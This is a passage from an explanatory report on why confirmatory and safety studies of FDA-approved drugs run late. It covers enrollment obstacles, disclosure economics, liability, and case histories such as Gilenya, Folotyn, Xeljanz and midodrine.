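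The trial also lost more of its glatiramer group, about 26 percent of whom left early, compared with about 15 percent of those on either dose of fingolimod. Patients knew whether they were getting a pill or an injection, and the most common reason for leaving the glatiramer group was withdrawal of consent. Some may have left because they could get the pill on prescription, although others may have been tired of daily injections.

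The Gilenya case is good evidence that enrollment can be a genuine obstacle, because Novartis opened many sites and recruited for more than four years. It is weaker evidence that approval caused the difficulty, because people with multiple sclerosis had many other drugs to choose from, and a trial might have struggled to recruit them even if Gilenya had not been on sale.

### Trials already running at approval

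If approval drives patients away from trials, sponsors should do better by starting the confirmatory trial before approval. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* (July 2022) reports that the FDA's cancer center found conversion to full approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it was not.

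Two later counts found similar results. The FDA (2023) presented one to its outside cancer advisers. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is a separate analysis of approvals from 1992 to 2022. The figures below are all median years after accelerated approval and concern trials of benefit.

| Source | Outcome | Trial running at approval | Trial not running |
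|---|---|---|---|
| The Cancer Letter | Conversion | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| The Cancer Letter | Withdrawal | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| FDA | Either | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Tibau and colleagues | Conversion | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Tibau and colleagues | Either | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The FDA's gap in conversion times is large, but it doesn't show that approval makes enrollment harder. Suppose every trial takes five years and approval has no effect on enrollment. A trial that starts on the day of approval will finish five years later, and one that starts two years before approval will finish three years after it. This head start alone would produce the gap.

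Sponsors that start early may also have better drugs. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.2 years for drugs that turned out to lengthen survival and 3.7 years for the rest. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious type of warning from the start took 4.6 years, and the others took 2.9. They tested these factors separately, so their results can't show how much of the gap would remain between equally good drugs.

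The FDA's list of cancer approvals, published by The Cancer Letter, shows a similar pattern. The confirmatory trial was not running at approval for 10 of the 21 uses that were later withdrawn, compared with a quarter of those that converted to full approval. Weaker drugs seem more likely to have confirmatory trials that start late, though 21 withdrawals is a small sample.

Pazdur criticized thinly funded companies for seeking approval first. Those companies would start their confirmatory trials late, and they might also run them slowly for lack of money.

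The gap is probably larger than it looks, because Tibau and colleagues left out 34 approvals that had neither converted nor ended in withdrawal, and these likely include some of the slowest trials.

None of these comparisons measures how many patients the same trial enrolled each month before and after approval, which would be a more direct test. They still support starting trials early, because an earlier start shortens the time patients spend taking an unproven drug even if approval has no effect on enrollment.

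### What the FDA means by "underway"

The 2022 reform let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway" before approval but left the word undefined. The agency proposed a definition in the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance document. A trial would generally count as underway if it met three conditions:

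- its target completion date is consistent with diligent, timely work;
- the sponsor's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time;
- it has begun enrolling patients.

The FDA would judge progress by how fast patients are joining and how many sites are open. Before applying for approval, sponsors should propose benchmarks, such as a number of patients enrolled by a certain date. If a sponsor misses one, the FDA would consider the sponsor's explanation and plan to catch up before deciding whether to approve the drug.

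A trial that begins with a small dose-finding phase would generally not satisfy the rule until patients enter the phase that tests the drug's benefit. Otherwise a sponsor could comply by enrolling a few people in a preliminary study.

The FDA may go further and require full enrollment before approval if it expects that recruiting or keeping patients afterward will be "especially challenging." According to the draft, the risk is greatest when a trial enrolls the same kind of patients who will be able to get the drug on prescription. Sponsors of such trials should complete all or much of their enrollment before approval. They should also recruit American patients early, since approval in the United States gives those patients another way to get the drug.

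Enrolling all of a trial's patients before the drug goes on sale solves the problem of finding them, but control patients can still leave or get the drug elsewhere once it is on sale. Full enrollment also takes time, during which patients outside the trial may have no access to a drug that works. Patient representatives at the workshop described by Phillips and colleagues opposed evidence requirements that delay access unnecessarily.

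Under the draft, however, the FDA might not insist on an early start if the trial has to wait for an event such as a disease outbreak, or if the disease is very rare and patients have few other options. For some rare diseases, a study without a randomized control group may be enough, which is easier to fill after approval.

The FDA was already applying the idea before it published the draft. In March 2024 it rejected odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, over the enrollment status of its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* (2025). Fierce Pharma's *FDA looks to clarify confirmatory trial mandate for accelerated approvals* reports that officials had sometimes asked for trials to be "underway" and sometimes "well underway," and that Regeneron's executives complained they didn't know what the FDA wanted. Pink Sheet reported that Pazdur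 had also said publicly that he would refuse accelerated approval without an ongoing confirmatory trial, even if the drug appeared safe and effective.

The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026. The law firm Gibson Dunn had warned in *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) that the new administration might not finalize it, but added that the FDA generally follows draft guidance. The power comes from the 2022 law, not the guidance.

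The policy covers only the confirmatory trials that follow accelerated approval, so it would not have required the unfinished Tavneos safety study to start before approval.

### Real obstacle or excuse

Sponsors can design trials to avoid much of the competition from prescriptions. They can recruit in countries where the drug is not yet on sale, or they can test the drug at an earlier stage of the disease than the approved use, which is common for cancer drugs. They can also compare the drug with an effective treatment instead of a placebo, as Novartis did, so that every patient gets something that works.

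Each of these choices has a drawback. Patients abroad may receive different care, so the results may not apply well to American patients. A trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease may not show whether the drug helps the patients now taking it. A drug's advantage is usually smaller over an effective treatment than over a placebo, so a trial that compares it with an effective treatment needs more patients.

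When a trial of a drug already on sale enrolls poorly, the drug's availability may not be the main reason. Folotyn, sold by Acrotech Biopharma, received accelerated approval in 2009 for peripheral T-cell lymphoma that had returned or resisted treatment. Mehta reports in *Timely Completion of Confirmatory Trials after Oncology Accelerated Approvals* that the FDA released the drug's first two confirmatory trials because of poor enrollment and replaced them. One was in people with the same lymphoma who had not been treated before, and the other was in people with a different lymphoma, so neither was in the patients covered by the approval. Doctors could still have prescribed Folotyn to them outside its approved use, but prescriptions probably competed with the trials less than they would have in the approved group.

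In 2014 the FDA required a new trial that would combine each drug with chemotherapy in newly diagnosed patients. The final plan was due in December 2015, but the sponsor did not submit a first plan until March 2022 or a final one until January 2023. Patients refusing to join could not have caused this seven-year delay, because the trial had not opened.

The confirmatory trial was delayed because the drugs changed owners, a required dose-finding trial of Folotyn finished about five and a half years late, and the FDA was slow to explain that it wanted more work on the dose. Some required safety studies were also more than a year late. The confirmatory trial opened in October 2023 with a dose-finding phase that would not count as "underway" under the draft guidance. The sponsor expected to report results in 2030, 21 years after Folotyn's approval and 16 years after Beleodaq's.

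FDA reviewers did not accept that the disease was too rare for a timely trial. They pointed to two randomized trials that had enrolled 421 and 452 newly diagnosed patients with the same group of lymphomas. The 421-patient trial was the confirmatory trial for romidepsin, which was already on sale for relapsed patients. It filled even though, according to the list in The Cancer Letter, it was not yet running when the drug received accelerated approval in 2011. Adding romidepsin to chemotherapy did not improve on chemotherapy alone and caused more severe side effects, and the sponsor gave up the 2011 approval in 2021.

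These cases suggest judging a sponsor's complaint about recruitment by what it did before it ran short of patients. Novartis had a plan, more than a hundred sites and a thousand patients, so its complaint is believable. Acrotech and the drugs' previous owners spent years without a final plan for the trial. Such delays may be common. According to BioSpace, NPR found in 2022 that 42 percent of outstanding confirmatory trials had started a year or more after approval or had not started at all. Difficulty enrolling patients can't explain why a trial has not opened, although a sponsor that expects difficulty may be in less of a hurry to begin.

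Sponsors can also foresee much of the difficulty, because a company knows before approval whether its trial will need patients who could soon get the drug on prescription. If it still waits until after approval to start enrolling them, it helps create the obstacle that it later blames for the delay. A sponsor that profits from delay has little reason to start earlier.

At the November 2023 meeting about the two drugs, several of the FDA's outside advisers proposed the more drastic step of taking one or both off the market, partly because randomized trials would then be easier to run, according to Pink Sheet. The FDA had not asked for this, because patients whose lymphoma had returned had few other treatments.

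## Fear of what the study will find

A sponsor may be able to pay for a study and find patients for it, but still not want the result because it might destroy sales. Such a sponsor would put the study off even if it were free, unlike one that delays only because the study costs money and brings in none.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a sponsor saves $500 million by never finishing its study. Fear accounts for $400 million of that, and indifference accounts for the other $100 million.

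Indifference and fear both produce late studies, but sponsors' behavior should differ between the two. If sponsors are indifferent, paying for their studies should get most of them to proceed, and the delay should depend little on a drug's prospects. If they are afraid, money will help less, and those who doubt their own drugs should be the slowest. Frightened sponsors should also resist studies by outsiders, even when those studies would cost them nothing.

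Weaker cancer drugs tended to have later and slower confirmatory trials, which test for benefit. This is consistent with sponsors fearing the results on one of these points. But a small benefit takes longer to detect than a large one, so trials of weak drugs would be slower even if their sponsors were eager for the answer.

### When silence gives a company away

Economists have shown that a company can't safely hide a bad test result when buyers know that every company has tested its product, because buyers treat silence as bad news. The company with the best result publishes it, and buyers then think less of the companies that stayed silent. The best of those now gains by publishing too, and so on until only the companies with the worst results are silent.

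That reasoning fails if buyers can't tell whether a company has run a test. An example with invented numbers shows what happens. Each of 100 companies sells a product that has a 60 percent chance of being safe. A company earns $200 million times the probability buyers assign to its product being safe. Half of the companies can test for $10 million, and the other half can't afford to test.

If disclosure is voluntary, the 50 companies with cheap tests use them. Thirty find that their products are safe and publish the results, while 20 find that theirs are unsafe and stay silent. Buyers see 70 silent companies, 30 of which have safe products, so each silent company earns 30/70 of $200 million, or about $86 million. If the law makes companies publish whatever they find, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, and an untested company earns $120 million. A company that tests has a 60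 percent chance of earning $200 million and a 40 percent chance of earning nothing, which also averages $120 million before paying for the test, so no company tests.

| Disclosure rule | Companies that test | Earnings without a test | Earnings after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 50 | $86 million | $86 million |
| Compulsory | 0 | $120 million | $0 |

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a paradox in which a seller declines to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In the example, if all 100 companies could test cheaply and disclosure were voluntary, all of them would test and disclose, because buyers would assume that any silent company was hiding something.

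*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes a more realistic version in which testing costs vary between companies. In this model, compulsory disclosure reduces testing but doesn't end it, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price. Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Buyers learn about companies' bad results under compulsory disclosure, but companies run more tests under voluntary disclosure, so buyers learn about more good results.

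More testing isn't always better, though. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure stops being ideal when sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. Drug sponsors usually do, because they ran the early trials.

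Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could fully control testing, it should also make companies disclose the results. A postmarketing requirement is an attempt to do both, because the FDA orders the study and receives the report. If the agency doesn't enforce the deadline, however, the sponsor has to disclose only the results it has, so its safest course is to not finish the study.

An overdue study looks less suspicious than a finished one whose results are missing. Novartis had real trouble recruiting patients for its low-dose Gilenya trial, but doctors can't easily tell a sponsor with that problem from one that is stalling. A sponsor that expects bad results can therefore delay its study and blame recruitment.

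### Penalties for knowing

Regulators can make ignorance more attractive to companies by penalizing only proven harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies this problem, with AI companies among its examples. In the paper's model, a company decides before launch how much to spend on looking for harm. The regulator can act only after launch, and can fine the company only if the harm is known.

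Suppose a product earns π and proof of harm brings a fine of L. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, an ignorant company keeps π and an informed one keeps π − L, so the company has no reason to look. Now suppose the regulator would ban an unexamined product with probability φ but allow it once the company had revealed the harm and paid the fine. Ignorance would then earn (1 − φ)π, and looking would pay only if

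L < φπ

With $200 million at stake and a 10 percent chance of a ban, the expected fine would have to be under $20 million, even if the investigation itself were free. (This simplified version leaves out the regulator's own investigation.)

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that companies have no incentive to investigate before launch if fines, bans and investigation budgets lead the regulator to make the best decisions after it. When the expected harm is modest, a company that finds evidence of harm only exposes itself to fines. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products, but the fines for known harm are so high that a company gains nothing by coming forward. To get companies to investigate, the regulator has to accept worse decisions after launch, for example by banning some products without proof or by limiting fines. A drug sponsor with an overdue study seldom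 faces a serious threat of a ban, so φ is small.

### What disclosure rules have done in practice

Companies hold back bad results when they can. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared mid-stage drug trials before and after a 2017 federal rule tightened the duty to publish results. Before the rule, companies reported 85 percent of successful trials within two years of completion but only 60 percent of unsuccessful ones. Afterward, they reported 92 percent and 75 percent.

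The median time to complete a trial also rose, from about 700 days to about 900, and companies were less likely to follow an early trial with another within a year. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from their rivals, rather than being discouraged from testing by compulsory disclosure. After the rule took effect, companies were less likely to start a trial when related trials had finished but not yet reported, which fear of their own results wouldn't explain. Most of the evidence compares trials before and after a single date, so other changes around 2017 may also have contributed.

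Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, apply the theory to trials of drugs already on sale. In their model, a compulsory register of trials combined with a database of results reveals everything companies learn, but it also deters some trials. They prefer a voluntary database if doctors are well informed enough to know when a company should have run a trial. Such doctors would assume that a missing result was a bad one, which would discourage companies from skipping trials.

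Doctors could in principle do this for required studies, since the FDA publishes the status of many of them. But few doctors seem to, given that Medicare and Medicaid spent billions on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue. Dahm and colleagues find that no policy is clearly best if doctors can't make these inferences, because society then has to choose between more trials and fuller reports of the trials that are run.

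### Liability pulls both ways

Lawsuits can discourage a sponsor from looking for harm or push it to look. American courts generally hold a drug company responsible for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. A company that learns of a danger has to warn doctors, which reduces sales, and its study gives injured patients evidence of what it knew and when. But a company that ignores warning signs can be found negligent for not investigating. Patients who sue on that ground usually have to show that a proper study would have revealed the danger, which is difficult if nobody has done one.

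The effect on testing depends heavily on whether a company has to pay for harms it didn't know about. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies under a negligence rule avoid liability by taking the care the law requires, so they have the same incentives to test as with no liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was, so staying ignorant doesn't reduce what it owes.

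Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) compare liability with two powers a regulator may have, approving products and ordering their withdrawal, in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a company that faces none of these sells its product immediately and never withdraws it. Strict liability gives the company a reason to withdraw a product that looks harmful. They assume that information is free once the product is on sale, but their setup also shows why a company might pay for a study.

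For example, a drug might earn $200 million a year and have a 20 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it would cost the company $500 million a year in damages. Without more information, the company expects to make $100 million a year. If a study could establish for certain whether the drug was harmful, the company would sell it only if it was safe, and would expect to make $160 million a year. The study would be worth up to $60 million a year to the company, even though it might end all sales.

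American drug companies are generally not liable for dangers they couldn't have known about, so the standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. But Henry and colleagues point to *Wyeth v. Levine*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that FDA approval of a drug and its label doesn't protect the manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. A year earlier, the court had sided with the manufacturer in a case about medical devices.

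Supporters of lawsuits argue that lawsuits lead to earlier disclosure and voluntary withdrawals, while opponents say they discourage innovation. Henry and colleagues would remove liability for products with large benefits to society beyond the company's profit, because liability might stop companies from developing them. Heavier penalties for withholding information might not increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who pays damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value, and finds that higher damages can lead the seller to disclose less often.

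### How often the news is bad

Fear is reasonable only if bad results are fairly common. For trials of benefit, the best figures come from Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024). *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all for more than five years. In confirmatory trials, the drugs lengthened survival or improved quality of life in 20 of these uses (43 percent) and did neither in 19 (41 percent). The other 7 had no results yet, so almost half of the uses with results showed no gain on either measure.

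The chance of losing the approval was much lower. Sponsors had withdrawn 10 of the 46 uses (22 percent), while 29 had converted to regular approval, including at least 9 with no demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. (Xu and colleagues cite these 9 out of all 46 approvals in the sample, not only the converted ones.) The withdrawal rate matters most to a sponsor, and it is close to the 20 percent risk in the earlier hypothetical example. But a sponsor that loses one use of a cancer drug often keeps selling it for others.

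A commentary in the trade publication BioCentury, *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, attacked the study for suggesting that the other drugs were useless. It pointed out that the FDA often hadn't required sponsors to show longer survival, and that a trial may be unable to show it because control patients often switch to the new drug, and in slow-growing cancers a survival trial could take a decade. Even the leukemia drug imatinib was converted to regular approval based on progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies.

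BioCentury also noted that many confirmatory trials don't test the approved group of patients, and Liu and colleagues' data support this. Of 48 uses that converted between 2013 and 2023, 30 ended up with a different approval from the original, such as one for treatment at an earlier stage.

These are good reasons not to count all 19 drugs as failures, but a sponsor with an effective drug may still fear the trial if it expects the result to understate the benefit. No comparable figure exists for how often required safety studies find harm.

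### Three studies that hurt their sponsors

The leukemia drug Mylotarg (gemtuzumab ozogamicin) is the case that looks most like a sponsor delaying a trial for fear of the results. Its confirmatory trial began four years after approval and led to the drug's withdrawal. But the FDA had left the trial's design to the sponsor, which may explain some of the early delay, and Herder, despite having access to interviews with senior FDA officials, found no clear reason for that delay.

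Two safety trials show what can happen when a sponsor does finish. In 2012 the FDA approved Xeljanz (tofacitinib), Pfizer's pill for rheumatoid arthritis, and required a large safety trial, ORAL Surveillance. The trial randomly assigned 4,362 patients to one of two doses of Xeljanz or to an older type of drug, a TNF inhibitor. All were at least 50 years old and had at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. The results were published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. Over a median of four years, 3.4 percent of the Xeljanz patients had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 2.5 percent of those on a TNF inhibitor. Cancer rates were 4.2 percent with Xeljanz and 2.9 percent with a TNF inhibitor.

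In 2021, the FDA strengthened the warnings on Xeljanz and restricted it to patients who had failed to respond to TNF inhibitors or couldn't tolerate them. Pfizer's sales of the drug fell from about $2.5 billion in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2022. The trial probably doesn't account for the whole drop, since sales of Rinvoq, a competing pill that received similar warnings, grew in 2022.

The FDA required Eisai to study the heart risks of its weight-loss drug Belviq (lorcaserin). In the CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 trial, 12,000 overweight or obese patients received either Belviq or a placebo for a median of about three years. The 2018 results were reassuring on heart risk, with nearly identical rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death (6.1 percent with Belviq and 6.2 percent with the placebo). But the FDA then examined the cancer data and found cancers in 7.7 percent of the Belviq patients and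 7.1 percent of the others. A gap that size could be due to chance, and Eisai disagreed with the FDA's interpretation, but the company withdrew the drug in 2020 at the agency's request.

So even a sponsor that is confident about the risk under study has reason to fear a large trial, because closely observing 12,000 patients may reveal a problem nobody was looking for.

Both companies finished their studies, which counts against the idea that fear usually stops sponsors from doing so. But Xeljanz had been on sale for about eight years before its main results came out, and Belviq for nearly seven before it left the market. We also know about these cases only because the sponsors finished. If fear did stop a study, nobody would know how much the results would have cost the sponsor.

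### Choosing an easier test

A sponsor that fears what a study will find can run one that is less likely to produce bad news, rather than none at all. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) analyzes this strategy in a model applied to drug safety after approval. In the model, the company wants to keep its product on the market longer than the regulator would like, and it chooses what tests to run and when.

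A weak test can give a company a better chance of keeping its drug on sale than a perfect test would, even if the regulator knows the test is weak. Suppose the regulator will withdraw a drug if it thinks the chance that the drug is dangerous is above 40 percent, and new injury reports have raised that chance to 50 percent. Without more evidence, it will withdraw the drug. A perfect test would clear the drug half the time. A weaker test that clears every safe drug and two out of three dangerous ones would clear it 83 percent of the time. The chance of danger after a clearance would be exactly 40 percent, just low enough for the regulator to leave the drug on sale.

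At first, companies in the model choose noisy tests that are unlikely to uncover harm, which Orlov and colleagues call "strategic ignorance." If bad news keeps coming from other sources, the companies eventually run an informative test and withdraw the product themselves if the test confirms the problem. The evidence for this pattern in real drug recalls is only anecdotal. *Test Design*, another theoretical paper, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a higher standard could make buyers better informed.

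In trials of benefit, the easier test is often another surrogate endpoint. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 19 relied on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and 7 on how many patients' tumors responded, which is the kind of measure that usually supports the initial accelerated approval. The remaining use was converted even though its confirmatory trial was negative.

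The 7 conversions based on tumor response are the clearest examples of a sponsor repeating the original kind of evidence. Progression-free survival is a more demanding measure than tumor shrinkage, and for some cancers it may be the best available. The FDA also has to accept the measures sponsors use, and accepting a surrogate can be a deliberate form of the leniency that Xu and colleagues describe.

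Sponsors have a say in how the studies are designed, often out of public view. A former FDA director told Herder that companies don't want the agency's instructions on study design in the approval letter, because the FDA posts that letter on its website. They prefer to work out the design with the agency confidentially over the following weeks and months. By then the drug is on sale, and the agency has less leverage to insist on a demanding study.

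### Direct evidence of motive

There is little direct evidence that sponsors delay required studies because they fear the results. The best-known internal document on a related decision concerns the painkiller Vioxx. *The New York Times* reported in 2004 that Merck executives had met in 2000 to consider a trial of the drug's heart risks. A slide for the meeting listed the lack of a pressing marketing need as a reason not to run the trial, which reflects indifference. The slide also said the trial would send an unfavorable message. That is closer to fear, but the worry seems to have been that running the trial would make people suspicious, whatever the result. Merck's scientists also doubted that the trial was feasible because it might have needed 50,000 patients.

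Merck didn't run that trial. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a different trial, meant to show that the drug prevented colon polyps, found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. The FDA hadn't required the heart trial and then had no power to order one, so the case doesn't show how a sponsor behaves when the law requires a trial.

Better documents on whether the sponsor feared the results may not exist for most late studies. A sponsor can delay a trial for years by giving it too few staff or taking months to answer the FDA's comments on the plan, without anyone writing down that the company doesn't want to know the results.

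## Why regulators leave unproven products on the market

A sponsor loses little from a late or failed study unless the FDA acts on it. Since 1992 the agency has had a fast procedure for withdrawing an accelerated approval when the confirmatory trial fails or the sponsor doesn't pursue it with "due diligence." As of mid-2009 it had never withdrawn a drug on either ground, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Sponsors had not met their confirmatory requirements for 36 of the 90 applications approved on surrogate endpoints, including several that were more than ten years old. Most of the evidence about the FDA's reluctance to withdraw drugs concerns these confirmatory trials, which test whether a drug benefits patients.

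### Refusing a drug and taking one away

The medical stakes may be the same whether the FDA rejects a drug or withdraws it later, but only a withdrawal has opponents who can describe what they are losing. When the FDA rejects a new drug that works, most of the patients who would have done better on it have never taken it, and nobody can say which ones it would have helped. Withdrawing the same drug after five years on the market takes it from people who fill a prescription every month and whose doctors chose it for them. It also hurts the company's staff and shareholders, who depend on the sales.

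Some patients will oppose withdrawing a drug even if it does nothing. Suppose 10,000 people start taking a useless drug for a condition whose symptoms come and go, and 30 percent of them would have improved anyway. The 3,000 who feel better have good reason to credit the drug and stay on it, while most of the others stop taking it. If the regulator proposes a withdrawal a few years later, it will hear from up to 3,000 patients who believe the drug works for them. The number grows with sales, so the longer a study is delayed, the harder it becomes to act on the result.

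### How FDA officials describe the problem

Herder (2019) interviewed 23 current and former FDA leaders, including center and office directors, senior lawyers and a commissioner, about studies required after approval. The leaders blamed limited resources, poor coordination within the agency, weak legal powers and the politics of withdrawing a drug that companies and patients want to keep.

One official told Herder that getting the data may be a smaller problem than being able to use it. By the time a trial fails, the official said, "There's now a huge and vocal constituency for the product," and some of those people have money at stake. Another official said that companies accept accelerated approval on the understanding that the product will be withdrawn if the trial fails, but afterward "view it as a vested right." The second official thought the agency is sometimes scared to take that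 approval away.

The FDA's review deadlines also draw staff away from drugs it has already approved. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it aims to review applications within set times (six months for priority drugs). Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, described a "fire drill at the end of the review process." Another official said a promising new drug would probably get attention before the plan for a postmarketing study, because the new drug was "the squeaky wheel that gets the grease."

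GAO's audit supports this account. GAO checked sponsors' yearly progress reports for 19 required studies and found that the FDA's medical reviewers had never looked at just over half of them. Sponsors had been late with reports on 12 studies in GAO's sample, and the FDA had sent a warning letter about one of them. Reviewers said new applications took priority. The FDA has since hired a contractor to go through the reports, so its monitoring has probably improved.

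Although officials have an obvious reason to blame outside pressure for their agency's inaction, the interviews are consistent with what the FDA did in the two cases below, both of which have long public records.

### Midodrine from 1996 to 2009

Midodrine treats orthostatic hypotension, a fall in blood pressure when a person stands up that causes dizziness or fainting. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on September 6, 1996, under the brand name ProAmatine, because it raised patients' blood pressure one minute after they stood. Nobody had shown that it helped them carry out daily activities, and the label included that caveat. The approval letter gave an estimate of three to four years for the confirmatory trials.

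Shire acquired ProAmatine, the brand-name version of midodrine, when it bought the original sponsor in 1999. Shire later said that it had completed the required trials and that the FDA had found them inconclusive, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA proposes withdrawal of marketing approval for midodrine hydrochloride*. GAO said the sponsor had not managed to design and run an adequate study. Either way, ProAmatine earned millions of dollars and had no generic competition until 2003. The FDA then approved five generic versions, although the drug's benefit was still unverified.

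In August 2007 the FDA warned every company with an approved version of midodrine that it could withdraw all the approvals, including those for generics, unless someone verified the drug's benefit. It repeated the threat in August 2008. In a third letter, in August 2009, it gave the companies until April 12, 2010, to enroll half the patients, until June 12 to enroll all of them, and until October 12 to submit full reports, according to Karst (2010), in *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals*.

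The companies had some reason to doubt that the FDA would withdraw approval. In its 2009 reply to GAO, the agency argued that a fast withdrawal of midodrine would be inappropriate because no other approved drug treated the condition. It also rejected GAO's advice to specify when it would withdraw drugs, saying this would be "difficult, if not impossible." A sponsor reading that reply could reasonably have thought it had almost no chance of losing its approval.

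### Who pays for the study once there are generics

By 2007 midodrine also had a free-rider problem. A study that verified the drug's benefit would protect every company's sales, whoever paid for it.

Suppose six companies each earn $1 million a year from the drug and a study costs $4million. If they split the cost, they would recover it in eight months. A company that paid alone would need four years, while its five competitors kept selling the same tablets without spending anything. Each company therefore does best if another pays. Threatening to withdraw all versions at once doesn't solve this, because each company can still hope that another will pay first.

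In its 2007 letter, the FDA looked for a way around the problem. Several generic companies had asked whether a company that completed the study would get three years of exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve competing copies that rely on the same research. The agency asked for comments on whether companies could share the exclusivity, whether one that paid less than half the study's cost would qualify, and whether the FDA could withdraw the approvals of companies that didn't contribute. The last question mattered most, because exclusivity is worth little if five competitors are already on the market and can stay there.

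A year later the agency answered only part of this. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Comments Concerning Midodrine HCl Exclusivity Issues* (2008) reports that a company could earn the three years of exclusivity if it met the usual legal criteria, but that the FDA wouldn't decide about joint studies until after it had approved an application. Companies would have had to pay for a study before finding out about the reward, and none of them started one.

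Shire had even less reason to pay. By 2010 its yearly revenue from ProAmatine was only $500,000, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, and the company said more tests weren't worthwhile. Shire had the market to itself until 2003, and a trial would have been easy to justify then. The FDA waited until 2007 to send its first letter, so it missed the only period when a single company would have gained from a good result.

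### The proposed withdrawal and the retreat

On August 16, 2010, the FDA proposed to withdraw every version of midodrine, the first time it had issued such a notice for a drug with accelerated approval. About 100,000 Americans had filled prescriptions for midodrine in 2009, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in Fierce Pharma's *FDA Proposes Withdrawal of Low Blood Pressure Drug*. The FDA told patients to keep taking their tablets and ask their doctors about other treatments. It was also working on a program to let current patients keep getting the drug after a withdrawal.

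In *Midodrine's Updates*, a physician's blog, Dr. Wes (2010) describes flooded phone lines and doctors who could think of no alternative to offer. Two days after the FDA's notice, Shire announced that it would stop making ProAmatine at the end of September. Shire had told the agency the previous November, but to patients the drug seemed to be disappearing within weeks.

The Heart Rhythm Society, which represents heart specialists, protested on August 24 that the FDA had found no problem with midodrine's safety or effectiveness. In a letter published by ASN, medical societies with about 60,000 members urged the agency to keep the drug available. They conceded that clinical data were lacking and relied on their members' "collective experience and expertise." Such experience can mislead when the patients who feel no benefit have already stopped taking a drug. The societies' judgment could also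 have been right, since doctors sometimes see a patient faint without a drug and stand up with it.

Within a month, an FDA spokesperson said the agency would "continue to allow access to the drug" while companies collected data, according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update*, though the agency didn't formally drop its proposal to withdraw it. Shire reversed its decision to leave the market and said it would fight the withdrawal.

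Shire asked for a public hearing, but the FDA did not schedule one. The two sides then argued over how to design new trials, and at one point Shire declared an impasse. According to BioSpace's *FDA, Shire Reach Deal on ProAmatine Trials*, they agreed that Shire would run two more trials by the end of 2014 and that there would be no hearing. Generic midodrine would stay on sale in the meantime.

### What the midodrine trials found

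Both trials began in May 2012, more than 15 years after approval. They recruited people who were already taking midodrine and compared it with a placebo for a day, under observation. Other trials are hard to fill because patients can get the drug by prescription instead, but this was less of a problem here, since nobody had to stop taking midodrine for long.

In the larger trial, 98 patients briefly stopped taking midodrine to see how they did without it. The eligible ones went back on it for about two weeks, and 67 of them then took a single dose of either midodrine or a placebo. Patients failed the test if they became much dizzier than before and had more or worse fainting episodes after standing up. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Phase 4, Randomized-withdrawal, Double-blind, Placebo controlled, Parallel-group Study* (2015), 10 of the 33 patients on midodrine failed,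 compared with 15 of the 34 on the placebo. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight disadvantage, so the trial was too small to settle whether midodrine helps.

In the smaller trial, each patient took midodrine on one day and a placebo on another, and each time was strapped to a table that tilted them upright for up to 45 minutes. Smith, Wan and colleagues (2016) analyzed 19 patients in *Clinical benefit of midodrine hydrochloride in symptomatic orthostatic hypotension*. The patients lasted an average of 27 minutes before feeling faint on midodrine and 18 minutes on the placebo, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Several of the researchers worked for Shire.

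The tilt-table result is decent evidence that midodrine does something patients can feel. It doesn't show an "improved ability to carry out activities of daily living", the benefit that the 1996 label described as unverified. The larger trial also shows why doctors' impressions are a weak guide. More than half the patients who got a placebo passed the test, although all of them had been relying on midodrine.

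The two trials took 13 and 18 months, so neither recruitment nor time had evidently been the obstacle for most of the previous 15 years. Shire ran them after the FDA formally proposed to withdraw the drug, which suggests that a credible threat of withdrawal can get a study done even if the agency never withdraws the drug.

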